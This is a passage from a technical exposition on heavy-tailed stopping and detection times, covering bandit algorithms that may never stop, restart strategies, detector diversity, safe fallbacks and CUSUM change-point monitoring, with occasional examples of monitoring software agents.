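Regret algorithms run for as long as the user wants. Successive Elimination is supposed to stop and identify the best arm, but it may never do so. It pulls the remaining arms in turn and discards any whose average reward falls below the highest average by more than a margin that shrinks as data accumulate.

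In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the algorithm may never stop, using an example with three arms. The arms' rewards are normal with variance 1 and means 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. If the best arm's first reward is low enough, the algorithm discards that arm immediately. The two remaining arms have the same mean, so the algorithm is left testing for a difference that doesn't exist.

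Chance alone could still separate the two equal arms, but if this doesn't happen early, it probably never will, because the required margin grows relative to the random variation. When δ, the allowed chance of error, is 0.01, the margin is 2.4 standard deviations of the difference between the arms' averages after one pull of each arm, and 4.9 after 10,000 pulls of each.

Balagopalan and colleagues ran Successive Elimination 1,000 times on these three arms with δ = 0.01 and cut off every run that reached 30,000 steps. This cut-off was generous, because the margin shrinks to the true gap of 0.1 after about 4,500 pulls of each arm, or 13,600 steps in total. Even so, some runs were still going at 30,000 steps. These were the runs mentioned earlier that had eliminated the best arm. A finite simulation can't show that a run would never stop, but the proof shows that this happens with positive probability.

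The proof's lower bound on that probability, about 10^(−299) for δ = 0.01, is too small to be useful in practice. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute this to a loose argument, and they report that a substantial share of 100,000 further runs failed to finish across a wide range of values of δ.

Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near-ties have almost the same effect. If the two runners-up differed by 0.001, a run that had lost the best arm would eventually stop, but typically only after about 170 million pulls.

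Balagopalan and colleagues prove the same result for *KL-LUCB*, which never formally discards an arm. At each step it pulls the arm with the highest average and, among the others, the one with the highest upper confidence bound. After a very bad first reward, the best arm's upper bound can lie below those of the other two arms. In the version they analyze, an arm's bound changes only when the algorithm pulls that arm, so it may never pull the best arm again. KL-UCB does pull it again after a long but finite wait, because its bound for an arm keeps rising while that arm goes unpulled.

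### What happens in the remaining δ

Both algorithms come with a deadline guarantee for T, which is now the time at which the algorithm stops. The guarantee lets a run miss the deadline with probability up to δ, and such a run may never end. For example, if an algorithm misses a deadline with probability at most δ/2, we can add a first step that sends it into an endless loop with probability δ/2. The new algorithm still misses the deadline with probability at most δ, but it has a positive chance of never stopping.

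Applying the guarantee with smaller and smaller values of δ doesn't close this gap, because δ is a setting of the algorithm. Running Successive Elimination with δ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01 widens its margins and changes when it stops. The two deadlines therefore apply to two different random times and can't be combined into a tail curve for either one. In the corollary of Castellano and colleagues for machines that leave at their first failure, δ appears only in the analysis. The same T meets the deadline for every δ at once, so that result does give an exponential tail.

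Using a single δ also ties together two risks that a user may want to set separately. Someone might accept a 5% chance of choosing the wrong arm but only a one-in-a-million chance of missing the deadline. The correctness guarantee limits only the chance that the algorithm stops with a wrong answer, so a run that never stops doesn't count as an error.

Many guarantees about the average stopping time can also hide long delays because they describe only the limit of E[T]/log(1/δ) as δ goes to zero. If E[T] were 1,000 × log(1/δ) + 1,000,000, the limit would be 1,000. It would leave out the extra million steps, which would make up more than 99% of the expected time at δ = 0.01. Balagopalan and colleagues point to simulations by Jourdan and colleagues in which an algorithm with a nearly optimal limit still had a heavy-tailed stopping time.

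Some algorithms of this type can run forever, but LUCB1, an older one, stops with probability 1 and has a finite mean stopping time. Both facts follow from a bound that holds for a fixed δ and all sufficiently large t, under which the probability that LUCB1 is still running after t samples is at most 4δ/t². For the three arms above and δ = 0.01, the bound starts to apply at about 289,000 samples, where it is already below one in a trillion. This bound shrinks only as a power of t, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues construct algorithms whose stopping times have nearly exponential tails.

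## Getting a guarantee against long delays

Someone who has only a bound on the mean detection time can get a usable deadline either by proving more about the procedure or by changing it. Proving more is worth trying first because it doesn't increase the running time.

### What each assumption buys

Markov's inequality holds for any quantity that can't be negative, so it also holds for powers of T. If the p-th moment, E[T^p], is finite, then

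P(T ≥ t) ≤ E[T^p]/t^p.

A known mean gives a bound that falls as 1/t, and a known second moment gives one that falls as 1/t². An assumption about the near future does much better. Suppose that as long as the condition is undiscovered, the next m steps will find it with probability at least q, whatever has happened so far. Then for every whole number k,

P(T > km) ≤ (1 − q)^k.

The table shows what each assumption is worth for the exponential detector with a mean of 100 days.

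| What the planner knows | Deadline for δ = one in a million (days) |
|---|---|
| E[T] = 100 | 100 million |
| E[T²] = 20,000 | 141,000 |
| E[T⁴] = 2.4 billion | 7,000 |
| At least a 63% chance of detection in every 100 days, whatever has happened | 1,400 |
| The exact distribution | 1,382 |

The sixteenth moment would bring the deadline down to about 1,600 days, but nobody could estimate that moment from test records, because it depends almost entirely on delays too rare to appear in them. Higher moments can also be infinite. The Lomax detector with shape 1.5 has no finite moment of order 1.5 or above, so its moment bounds always fall more slowly than t^(−1.5). Even a finite moment may not help at the time that matters. The mixture's second moment is 515,000, which gives a bound of 52% at day 1,000, looser than the 10% bound from the mean. The second moment gives the better bound only after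 day 5,150.

### The block argument

The proof of the last bound divides time into blocks of m steps.

1. To outlast k + 1 blocks, a condition must outlast the first k and then one more. So P(T > (k + 1)m) equals P(T > km) times the chance of surviving the next block, given survival so far.
2. Many different histories can leave the condition undiscovered after k blocks. The chance of surviving the next block is an average over those histories. By assumption it is at most 1 − q for each of them, so the average is at most 1 − q too.
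3. Each block therefore multiplies the tail probability by at most 1 − q. The tail probability starts at no more than 1, so after k blocks it is at most (1 − q)^k.

Adding up the tail probabilities gives E[T] ≤ m/q, so the same assumption bounds the mean.

The argument also turns some bounds on the mean into exponential tail bounds. If the expected *remaining* time is at most B from every possible history, Markov's inequality gives at least a 50% chance of detection in the next 2B steps, so the bound on the probability of no detection halves with each block of 2B steps. Algorithm 1 of Castellano and colleagues has this property because crossing off unsafe arms only shortens the remaining work. With the corrected mean of 291,000 rounds, each block is 582,000 rounds, and 20 blocks give a deadline of 11.6 million rounds for δ equal to one in a million. The arm-by-arm bound is seven times tighter,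 but the block argument needs only a bound on the mean that holds from every history.

The phrase "whatever has happened so far" is essential. The mixture detector finds 85.6% of defects in the first 100 days. If every later 100-day block had the same chance of finding a remaining defect, the risk of a delay beyond 1,000 days would be 0.144^10, or about 4 in a billion. The actual risk is 0.8%, about two million times higher, because nearly all the defects left after 1,000 days are hard ones, and the next 100 days will find only 2% of those.

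A falling chance of detection can cause similarly long delays, even when all defects are equally hard to find. Suppose testers run out of new ideas, so that their chance of finding a particular defect is 1/2 in the first month, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance that it survives k months is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ..., which equals 1/(k + 1). The testers are certain to find the defect eventually, but the expected time is infinite. If the monthly chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all such defects are never found, even though the testers have some chance of success every month.

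The block condition is sufficient for an exponential tail but not necessary. The relaxed rule of Castellano and colleagues doesn't satisfy it. In the earlier example, an arm's score is −162 after 3,000 harmless pulls, and at least 239 damages must follow before the player discards the arm. Longer harmless runs lower the score further, so no fixed block length works for every history. The rule still has an exponential tail, as the bound based on 1/√L showed, because histories that bad are exponentially rare.

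### Why every deadline needs a detection floor

No method gives a deadline that holds for all unsafe conditions. The reason involves the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if one observation is always enough to tell them apart.

Consider a test that raises an alarm on a safe system with probability at most α. Whether it has raised an alarm by step n depends only on the first n observations (and perhaps on coin tosses of its own). The probability of that event can differ between a safe and an unsafe system by no more than the total variation distance between n safe and n unsafe observations. So

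P(alarm by step n, if unsafe) ≤ α + total variation distance over n observations.

The distance over n observations is at most n times the distance for one. For any fixed deadline n, some unsafe conditions are so close to safe that the distance over n observations is practically zero, so the test detects them hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

Suppose a safe system never fails and an unsafe one fails once in a million trials, independently each time. A record without failures could come from either, so the distance over n trials is the chance of at least one failure, 1 − 0.999999^n. After 10,000 trials it is 1%, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 6% chance of detecting the unsafe system. A tester who wants 99% detection and no false alarms needs ln(100) × 1,000,000, or about 4.6 million trials. Allowing 5% false alarms reduces this only to 4.55 million, because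 the best use of the allowance is to flag 5% of the records without failures at random.

If safe systems also fail sometimes, the number of trials required depends on the gap between the permitted failure rate and the unsafe system's rate. With a limit of 10% and an unsafe rate of 10.1%, the same inequality requires about 1.3 million trials for 99% detection with 5% false alarms. Agrawal and colleagues show that as α goes to zero, the detection time in practically every run, not just on average, grows at least as fast as log(1/α) divided by the divergence between the unsafe system and the nearest safe one. This holds if lowering α never makes the test stop sooner.

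A deadline guarantee therefore has to include a detection floor, such as "for every condition that causes a failure at least once in a million trials". Testing can't rule out conditions below the floor, because a system with such a condition would also produce a long clean record. The floor has to be based on knowledge of how the system can fail, or on a decision that conditions below it do too little harm to matter.

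### Restarting a slow procedure

When a procedure's long delays come from its own random choices, restarting it can limit them. Markov's inequality implies that a procedure with mean running time m finishes within 2m with probability at least 1/2. If it hasn't finished by then, its user can stop it and start again with new random choices. Twenty such runs take at most 40m in total, and the chance that none of them finishes is at most 1/2^20, or just under one in a million.

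Alt, Guibas and colleagues (1992), in *A Method for Obtaining Randomized Algorithms with Small Tail Probabilities*, start from this rule and ask how much better a restart strategy can do. They consider *Las Vegas algorithms*, whose answers are always correct but whose running time is random. One of their strategies uses increasing cutoffs, chosen so that n runs take at most nm in total and all fail with probability at most n!/n^n. With three runs, for example, the cutoffs are m/3, 5m/6 and 11m/6, and the chance that all three fail is at most about 22%. Another strategy draws each cutoff from an exponential distribution with mean m, and the chance that this strategy is still running at time t is at most e^(1−t/m).

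| Strategy, when the mean m is known | Time by which at most one run in a million is unfinished |
|---|---|
| No restarts, Markov's inequality | 1,000,000m |
| Restart every 2m | 40m |
| Seventeen runs with increasing cutoffs | 17m |
| Random exponential cutoffs | 14.8m |
| Limit for any restart strategy | 13.8m |

The limit in the last row comes from a procedure whose running time is exponentially distributed with mean m. The time it has already run doesn't change the distribution of the time remaining, so restarting makes no difference, and the probability that it takes longer than t is e^(−t/m) under every strategy.

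These strategies require knowing m. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a schedule for the case in which nothing is known about the running time. In some small unit of time, the cutoffs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

After every two runs of a given length, the user does one run of twice that length. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time. Whatever the best cutoff is, the schedule spends a reasonable share of its time on runs close to that length.

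*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) briefly explains why this works. If the distribution of running times were known, the best strategy would use the same cutoff for every run, because each failure returns the user to the original position. If that strategy takes time R on average, the schedule takes at most a constant times R log R. Luby and colleagues also proved that, without knowledge of the distribution, no strategy can always improve on that order of growth.

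Not knowing the mean makes the wait only moderately longer in practice. Suppose a procedure takes eight hours on average, but a user who doesn't know this follows the schedule in units of one hour. Twenty runs of at least 16 hours each are enough to reduce the chance that the procedure still hasn't finished to one in a million. The schedule completes the twentieth such run after 1,376 hours, whereas a user who knew the mean could restart every 16 hours and complete twenty runs in 320 hours.

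Restarts can help even when a procedure usually never stops. In one of Ashur and Har-Peled's examples, an algorithm finishes after one second with probability 1% and otherwise runs forever. Restarting it every second gives a mean of 100 seconds and an exponential tail. Running several copies in parallel without restarts is less reliable, because with ten copies there is about a 90% chance that none of them finishes.

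The choice of cutoffs can bring the heavy tail back. Doubling the cutoff after each failure makes the expected time infinite in this example, because each failed run takes twice as long as the one before, but the chance of getting that far falls by only 1%. Ashur and Har-Peled also propose a rule that picks a cutoff of t seconds with probability proportional to 1/t² and repeats until a run succeeds. They show that it does well with high probability. But the chance that the first cutoff exceeds s seconds is about 0.6/s, and 99% of the time the run lasts until the cutoff. The total time therefore has a tail at least about as heavy as 1/s and an infinite mean, although they claim in their abstract that all their strategies have a constant expected time and an exponential tail on a similar example. Anyone who uses this rule should cap the cutoffs.

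### Evidence from search problems

The best evidence that restarts work comes from programs that solve puzzles and scheduling problems by *backtracking*. They fill in one variable at a time and undo their latest choices when they reach a contradiction. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues made several leading programs break near-ties between choices at random, then ran them many times on the same problem.

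One problem was to complete a partly filled 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half of 10,000 runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't finished after a million. Gomes and colleagues attribute the long runs to bad early choices. A few critical variables largely determine the rest, and a program that sets them wrong at the start may explore an enormous number of combinations that can't lead to a solution.

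Restarts discard those early choices. On a 20-by-20 square, about 70% of runs failed to finish within 300 backtracks. Restarting the program after every four backtracks cut the failure rate within the same total to about 0.01%. Since 300 backtracks allow 75 short runs, each run needed only about a 12% chance of success to reach that rate. On a problem of routing packages by truck and plane, 70% of runs without restarts were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks, while only 5% of runs with restarts were unfinished after about 5,000.

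The cutoff matters a good deal. The package problem took 1,861 backtracks on average with a cutoff of 16, but 5,509 with a cutoff of 8 and 13,456 with one of 250. Gomes and colleagues found the schedule of Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman often too slow in practice. They preferred to find a good fixed cutoff by trial and error, which is possible for someone who solves many similar problems.

Restarts don't always help. On a block-stacking problem, Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail, and randomization with restarts cut the solution time only from 30 minutes to 23. Ashur and Har-Peled note that if the running time is spread evenly over an interval, the best strategy is never to restart. Wörz and Lorenz prove that restarts are useful for algorithms with long-tailed running times, where a long wait so far is a sign of a long wait to come. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025)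 applies restarts to robot planners that search for a path by random exploration, choosing restart times to reduce both the average and the tail of the planning time.

### Restarting a learning algorithm

Unlike a Las Vegas algorithm, a statistical test can stop with a wrong answer, and each restart gives it another chance to do so. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm on a safe system. If its user restarts it 19 times and accepts the first alarm from any of the 20 runs, the chance of a false alarm can rise to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Restarts also discard slowly accumulated evidence. Balagopalan and colleagues constructed two algorithms that get the benefit of restarts while limiting these losses. Like the algorithms that may never stop, both identify the best of K arms, but their stopping times have nearly exponential tails.

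The simpler one is FC-DSH, short for fixed-confidence doubling sequential halving. It works in phases.

1. A phase begins with all K arms and no data. The budget of the first phase is K log₂ K pulls, rounded up.
2. The algorithm divides the budget equally among about log₂ K stages. In each stage it pulls every remaining arm equally often, then keeps the half with the highest averages, using data from that stage only.
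3. When one arm is left, the algorithm calculates a confidence interval for every arm from the last stage in which it pulled that arm. If the winner's interval lies entirely above all the others, the algorithm stops and names the winner.
4. Otherwise it discards the data, doubles the budget and starts a new phase.

With eight arms, the first phase has 24 pulls. The algorithm pulls all eight arms once, then the best four twice, then the best two four times. The tenth phase has 12,288 pulls, and even the arms that drop out in its first stage get 512 each.

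Successive Elimination can run forever after one very bad reward, because an arm it has discarded never returns. In FC-DSH, a bad reward can ruin only one phase. The chance that a phase fails to separate the best arm falls exponentially with that phase's budget. Because budgets double, the latest completed phase always contains a substantial share of all pulls so far. The chance that the algorithm is still running after t pulls therefore falls almost exponentially in t. The intervals widen slightly with each phase so that the chances of a wrong answer, summed across phases, are at most δ.

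Pulling all arms equally often until one is clearly best would also give an exponential tail, but it wastes pulls on obviously inferior arms. Suppose the runner-up among 100 arms is 0.1 below the best and the other 98 are 1.0 below. The time scale for equal pulling is proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. For FC-DSH, the figure is 200, ignoring logarithmic factors.

BrakeBooster, the other algorithm, wraps an existing one. The existing algorithm must have a deadline guarantee, but the user doesn't need to know the deadline. The user sets the existing algorithm's allowed error δ₀ to about 3.4% or less, and BrakeBooster then works as follows.

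1. It runs the existing algorithm many times with fresh data, giving each run the same limited budget of pulls.
2. A run that stops within its budget votes for the arm it names. A run that uses up its budget casts no vote.
3. If more than half of the runs cast no vote, BrakeBooster moves on to another combination of budget and number of runs.
4. Otherwise it stops and names the arm with the most votes.

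The user doesn't know whether the problem needs longer runs or more of them, so BrakeBooster tries both. With an overall error limit of δ = 0.01 and δ₀ at its maximum, it starts with 22 runs of a base length. The next round has 88 runs of that length, then 44 of twice the length. The round after that has 264 runs of the base length, then 132 of twice the length, then 66 of four times the length. Within a round, each combination of run count and length has the same total budget.

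Once the budget per run exceeds the existing algorithm's unknown deadline, each run has at most a 3.4% chance of casting no vote. With 22 independent runs, the chance that more than half cast no vote is about one in a trillion, and it falls exponentially as the number of runs grows. Voting also limits wrong answers, since a majority of runs is very unlikely to make a mistake even if a single run is fairly likely to. A wrapper around an algorithm with a 3.4% error can reach an error of one in a million by starting with 59 runs instead of 22.

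Balagopalan and colleagues tested BrakeBooster around Successive Elimination on four arms with means of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. All 1,000 trials stopped within the limit of a million pulls. The wrapped version had finished a smaller share of its trials at first, but it caught up with the original by about 50,000 pulls. They increased budgets and numbers of runs by a factor of 1.2 instead of doubling them, so the experiment doesn't test the exact version in the theorem. They say they aimed to show that such a tail is achievable, not to improve practical performance.

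A simpler fix is to let the algorithm stop once it finds an arm within some tolerance ε of the best. This guarantees that Successive Elimination stops, but Balagopalan and colleagues show that the delay can still be of order K/ε², even on problems where the algorithm usually finishes much sooner. For three arms and a tolerance of 0.01, K/ε² is 30,000.

### When the defect is hard to find

Every restart argument assumes that a new run gets a new, independent running time. A restart gives a learning algorithm new data and a search program new random choices, but restarting a detector doesn't change the defect it is looking for. If a fault causes a failure once in a million trials, a detector that restarts after 10,000 trials still has to wait for the same rare failure.

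The 40m rule gives the wrong answer for the mixture detector if the planner uses the detector's overall mean of 100 days, because the same 1% of defects is hard in every run. After 4,000 days of restarts, about 4,500 defects in a million will remain, while the rule gives at most one in a million. To apply the rule correctly, the planner would have to use the mean for a hard defect, which is 5,050 days.

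A planner can find out which situation applies by running the detector many times on the same known defect with different random choices. If some runs are quick and others very slow, the delay comes from those random choices and restarts will help, but they won't if all the runs are slow. Gomes and colleagues studied many runs on single problems to separate the variability of the search from the variability of the problems.

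A defect that is hard for one detector to find may be easy for another. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) observed that some seemingly very hard problems became easy on some runs after a small change in how the program made its choices. The difficulty came from how the problem interacted with the details of the program. This suggests running detectors that work in different ways, such as a random tester alongside a program that analyzes the code.

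Suppose two detectors, running at the same time, each have the mixture's distribution. Here is the chance that a defect is still undiscovered after 1,000 days:

| Detectors | Chance after 1,000 days |
|---|---|
| One detector | 0.0082 |
| Two copies of the same detector | 0.0067 |
| Two different detectors, half of the first one's hard defects also hard for the second | 0.0034 |
| Two different detectors, hard defects unrelated | 0.000067 |

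Adding a second copy of the same detector mostly just doubles the rate at which hard defects are found, and that rate is so low that doubling it makes little difference. Adding a different detector whose blind spots are unrelated to the first's reduces the risk more than a hundredfold. In general, the chance that both detectors miss a defect equals the product of their separate chances of missing one plus the *covariance* of those chances across defects. The covariance is positive if the defects that one detector tends to miss are also harder for the other. A second detector designed to catch what the first misses can make the covariance negative, so that both miss a defect less often than they would if their misses were independent.

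Adding a second detector need not take extra testing time. If two unrelated detectors split the existing time, so that each runs at half speed, the chance of a defect surviving 1,000 days is still only 0.000083. Gomes and colleagues likewise found that portfolios of different strategies for search problems were quite effective when the individual strategies had heavy tails.

Somebody has to build and maintain the second detector, and its false alarms add to those of the first. The larger problem is that the table's last two rows differ fiftyfold solely because of how much the detectors' blind spots overlap. Measuring that overlap requires a collection of hard defects that neither detector's designers used, and a defect that both detectors miss may never enter the collection. Until someone has measured the overlap, a planner shouldn't multiply the two probabilities.

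### A deadline with a safe fallback

If no detector is good enough, the planner can still limit exposure by having the operator withdraw whatever is still in use at a fixed time t, whether or not anything has been detected, and switch to something already known to be safe. For example, a software agent's permission to delete files might expire after 30 days, leaving a person to do the deleting. The time spent in an unsafe condition is then the smaller of T and t, so it can't exceed t even if T is infinite.

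This guarantee doesn't need a detection floor. It is consistent with the limit on what tests can detect, because withdrawing everything at time t amounts to a test that always raises an alarm, with a false-alarm probability α of 1.

The company in the earlier example could tolerate $20,000 of harm, and it needed an exponential detector with a mean of 16.4 days to meet its 140-day deadline. If the company instead withdraws the system on day 140 and completes the switch within 11 days, the harm is certain to stay just under $20,000. The expected harm is also finite, however heavy the tail of T is, because h(T) can't exceed its value at the end of the switch.

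However, the fallback also removes safe systems. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 systems are unsafe. With the exponential detector just described, an average of only 0.01 unsafe systems remain undiscovered on day 140, so the company withdraws 950 safe systems, almost always without removing any unsafe ones. With the mixture detector, an average of 3.5 remain, and withdrawing everything looks more reasonable. A fallback is therefore most valuable where detection is weakest or replacement is cheap.

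The guarantee also depends on three conditions. The fallback must itself be safe, which may be doubtful if it has been idle for months or if switching to it is risky. The system being withdrawn must not be able to control the timer, since a fault that can also disable the timer removes the limit. Finally, the withdrawal must last, because if the operator puts the same unsafe system back into service, its exposure starts growing again, and after ten returns to service the total can reach 11t.

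An operator who can't withdraw everything permanently can make renewal depend on an inspection. If every inspection finds an existing unsafe condition with probability at least q, whatever earlier inspections showed, the block argument applies with one inspection per block, and the condition survives k inspections with probability at most (1 − q)^k. Repeating the same checklist each time doesn't meet this requirement, because a checklist that missed a defect once will probably miss it again.

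## Monitoring a running system for a change

In the problems so far, the unsafe condition existed from the first trial. But a system in service may be safe for months and then become unsafe, for example when a supplier updates the model behind a software agent. A monitor should raise an alarm soon after such a change, but not before it. The two usual measures of a monitor's performance are averages, which can hide early false alarms and long delays.

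Let ν be the day of the change and τ the day of the alarm. If τ comes before ν, the alarm is false. Otherwise the detection time is T = τ − ν + 1, counting the day of the change as day 1.

### A running score

Suppose an automatic check reviews a software agent's work each day. It gives a warning on 20% of days when the agent is safe and 80% of days when the agent is unsafe, independently from day to day. A warning is therefore four times as likely when the agent is unsafe as when it is safe, and a day without a warning is a quarter as likely.

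The best-known monitor for this problem is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which Page published in 1954. It works as follows.

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each day, the monitor adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is log 4 for a warning and −log 4 for a day without one. In units of log 4, the score goes up or down by 1.
3. If the score would fall below zero, the monitor sets it to zero.
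4. The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

Here is a run with a threshold of 4, in which the agent becomes unsafe on day 7:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

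The alarm comes on day 12, so T is 6 days. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) also adds up log-likelihood ratios, but it lacks step 3, which keeps a CUSUM score from falling below zero. A long safe history can therefore push an SPRT score far below zero and delay the alarm.

### Average run length and expected delay

The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected time until a monitor raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. While the agent is safe, the score takes 5 days on average to climb from 0 to 1, then 25 days to reach 2, 105 to reach 3 and 425 to reach 4. The ARL is the sum, 560 days. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) points out that 1/ARL is the frequency of false alarms if the operator restarts the monitor after each one. In this example, the operator would see about two false alarms every three years and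 could easily work out the staffing cost.

*Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2019) presents two standard measures of delay. *Lorden's criterion* is the largest expected delay over every possible day of the change and every possible record before it. *Pollak's criterion* is the largest expected delay over every possible day of the change, given that no false alarm came before it. Pollak's criterion averages over the earlier records instead of assuming the worst one.

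In the example, both delays are 6.1 days if they include the day of the change, because the monitor starts with a score of zero, which is the worst case. If the monitor has been running for a long time, its score may already be above zero when the change comes, and the average delay is about 5.7 days.

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 increases the ARL to 2,265 days but the expected delay to only 7.8 days. This favorable tradeoff is a large part of CUSUM's appeal. When the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no other monitor with the same ARL has a smaller Lorden delay.

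However, the "worst case" in these criteria covers only what happens up to the change. Both criteria average over the observations after it, so neither limits the chance of a very long delay.

The average run length (ARL) is also only a mean. A monitor could ignore the data and raise its alarm at either step 1 or step 2γ − 1, each with probability one half. Its ARL is then (1 + 2γ − 1)/2 = γ. With γ = 1,000 and one step per day, it meets a requirement of an average of 1,000 days between false alarms, but half the time it gives a false alarm on the first day, and otherwise it does nothing until day 1,999. Its expected detection delay would reveal the problem, but other bad monitors can have short expected delays. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) constructs a problem in which evidence of the change can't grow at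 any exponential rate. Even so, for any target ARL, some rule has an ARL within two steps of the target and a Lorden delay of at most two steps.

### The dispute over average run length

In 2008 Mei questioned whether the average run length to false alarm (ARL) is always informative. He showed that a monitor with a finite detection delay can have an infinite ARL when the data before the change come from a mixture of distributions.

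Suppose the daily check runs on many safe agents whose warning rates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, because some do easier work than others. With a threshold of 4, an agent with a 20% rate has an ARL of 560 days, and one with a 10% rate has an ARL of 9,220 days. As the rate p goes to zero, the ARL grows roughly as 1/p⁴, so it is finite for every agent with a rate above zero, but its average over the whole range is infinite. An infinite ARL doesn't mean that false alarms are rare, since about 11% of these agents will cause one within a year. If an agent's rate later jumps to 80%, the expected delay is at most 6.1 days.

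The journal published several replies. One of them, *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"*, agreed with Mei and argued that false detection is a local matter, so the probability of a false alarm should be limited over short periods. Other replies proposed a Bayesian treatment of the unknown starting condition, or accepted that the ARL is questionable when observations depend on one another.

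*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) compares two such local limits. The weaker one requires that the probability, calculated at the start, of the first false alarm falling in any given window of m days is at most α. A monitor that picks its alarm day at random from the first 3,000 days meets this limit for m = 30 and α = 1%. But if it has raised no alarm after 2,970 days, it is certain to raise one within the next 30.

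The stricter limit rules this out by requiring that, whenever no alarm has come yet, the chance of one in the next m days is at most α. It also guarantees a long ARL, because the monitor gets through each successive block of m days with probability at least 1 − α. Sokolov and colleagues derive

ARL ≥ 1 + m(1/α − 1),

which is 2,971 days for m = 30 and α = 1%. The converse fails, since no ARL, however large, implies a local limit.

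The main defense of the ARL predates Mei's paper. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, prove that for a broad class of monitors, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential when the threshold is high. A CUSUM score, for instance, keeps returning to zero while the system is safe. Each time, it starts over with the same small chance of reaching the threshold before it next returns to zero, so the number of attempts has a geometric distribution. Because an exponential distribution is fully determined by its mean, they call the ARL an "exhaustive performance metric."

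They also ran each monitor 100,000 times at each of several thresholds. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. For CUSUM at the highest threshold, they found a mean of 397.2 and a standard deviation of 396.8. Even at a mean of 19.8, the standard deviation was 19.2.

Some statisticians use this result to calculate the ARL, which may be too long to simulate directly. In *Discussion on Change Points From Sequential Detection to Biology and Back*, Chan and Lai (2022) estimate the chance of a false alarm within m steps and divide m by that chance. If the chance is 0.5% for 1,000 steps, the ARL is about 200,000 steps.

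Mei's example and this defense are compatible. Each agent in the pool has a nearly exponential time to a false alarm, with its own mean, but a mixture of exponentials with different means can have a heavy tail. An operator who knows how the safe system behaves can convert the ARL into a tail probability. For example, with an ARL of 560 days, the chance of a false alarm within a year is 1 − e^(−365/560), or 48%. This conversion doesn't work if the operator is unsure about the safe condition and the ARL is an average over the possible conditions.

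Moreover, the theorem concerns only the time to a false alarm. It gives no bound on the delay after a real change.

### Limiting the probability of a long delay

When there is a deadline, average delay is the wrong target. Sokolov and colleagues consider threats that do damage within a fixed time, so a late alarm is no more useful than a missed one. They propose maximizing the probability of detection within a set time, under the strict local limit on false alarms. Kuhn and colleagues keep the usual measures of delay but replace the ARL with a simpler requirement, that the chance of a false alarm in the first N steps is at most α. This implies an ARL of at least N(1 − α), and they prove that CUSUM remains nearly optimal under it when N is large.

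*High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) replaces both averages with probabilities. The monitor runs for a finite number of steps, H, called the *horizon*. The chance of a false alarm before the horizon must be at most δ_F. The *latency*, ℓ, is the smallest number of steps such that, whenever the change happens, the chance of a longer delay is at most δ_D. Changes that leave fewer than ℓ steps before the horizon are excluded. The aim is to minimize ℓ. In the terms used earlier, ℓ and δ_D are the t and δ of a deadline guarantee.

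They prove that for large H, no monitor can have a latency much below

(log H + log(1/δ_F) + log(1 − δ_F − δ_D))/K,

where K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the change. For the daily check, this average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 3.25, so K is 1.18.

The log H term appears because the operator has to spread the permitted false-alarm probability over the whole horizon. If the horizon is divided into H/ℓ windows of length ℓ, at least one window must have a false-alarm probability of at most about δ_F ℓ/H. A change at the start of that window has to trigger an alarm within it with probability close to 1. But ℓ observations can increase the probability of an alarm only by a factor of about e^(Kℓ), so ℓ has to grow with log H.

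CUSUM with a constant threshold has a finite ARL, so its chance of a false alarm approaches 1 as the horizon grows. Huang and Veeravalli assume that the monitor doesn't know the horizon, and therefore let the threshold rise over time. At step n it is

log(ζ(r) n^r/δ_F),

where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) = 1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + ... As with the SPRT, the likelihood ratio accumulated since any starting day j has a chance of at most δ_F/(ζ(r) j^r) of ever reaching ζ(r) j^r/δ_F while the system is safe. Adding up these chances over all starting days gives δ_F, so the chance of a false alarm is at most δ_F even if the monitor runs forever.

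The table applies this to the daily check over ten years (3,650 days), with δ_F = 1%. The delays are for a change near the end of that period, when the rising thresholds are highest.

| Monitor | Threshold after ten years | Chance of a false alarm in ten years | Mean delay (days) | Delay that fewer than one change in 1,000 exceeds (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold of 4 | 4 | 99.9% | 6.1 | 22 |
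| Constant threshold, chosen for ten years | 9 | 0.6% | 14.4 | 41 |
| Rising threshold, r = 1.1 | 12 | at most 1% | 19.4 | 50 |
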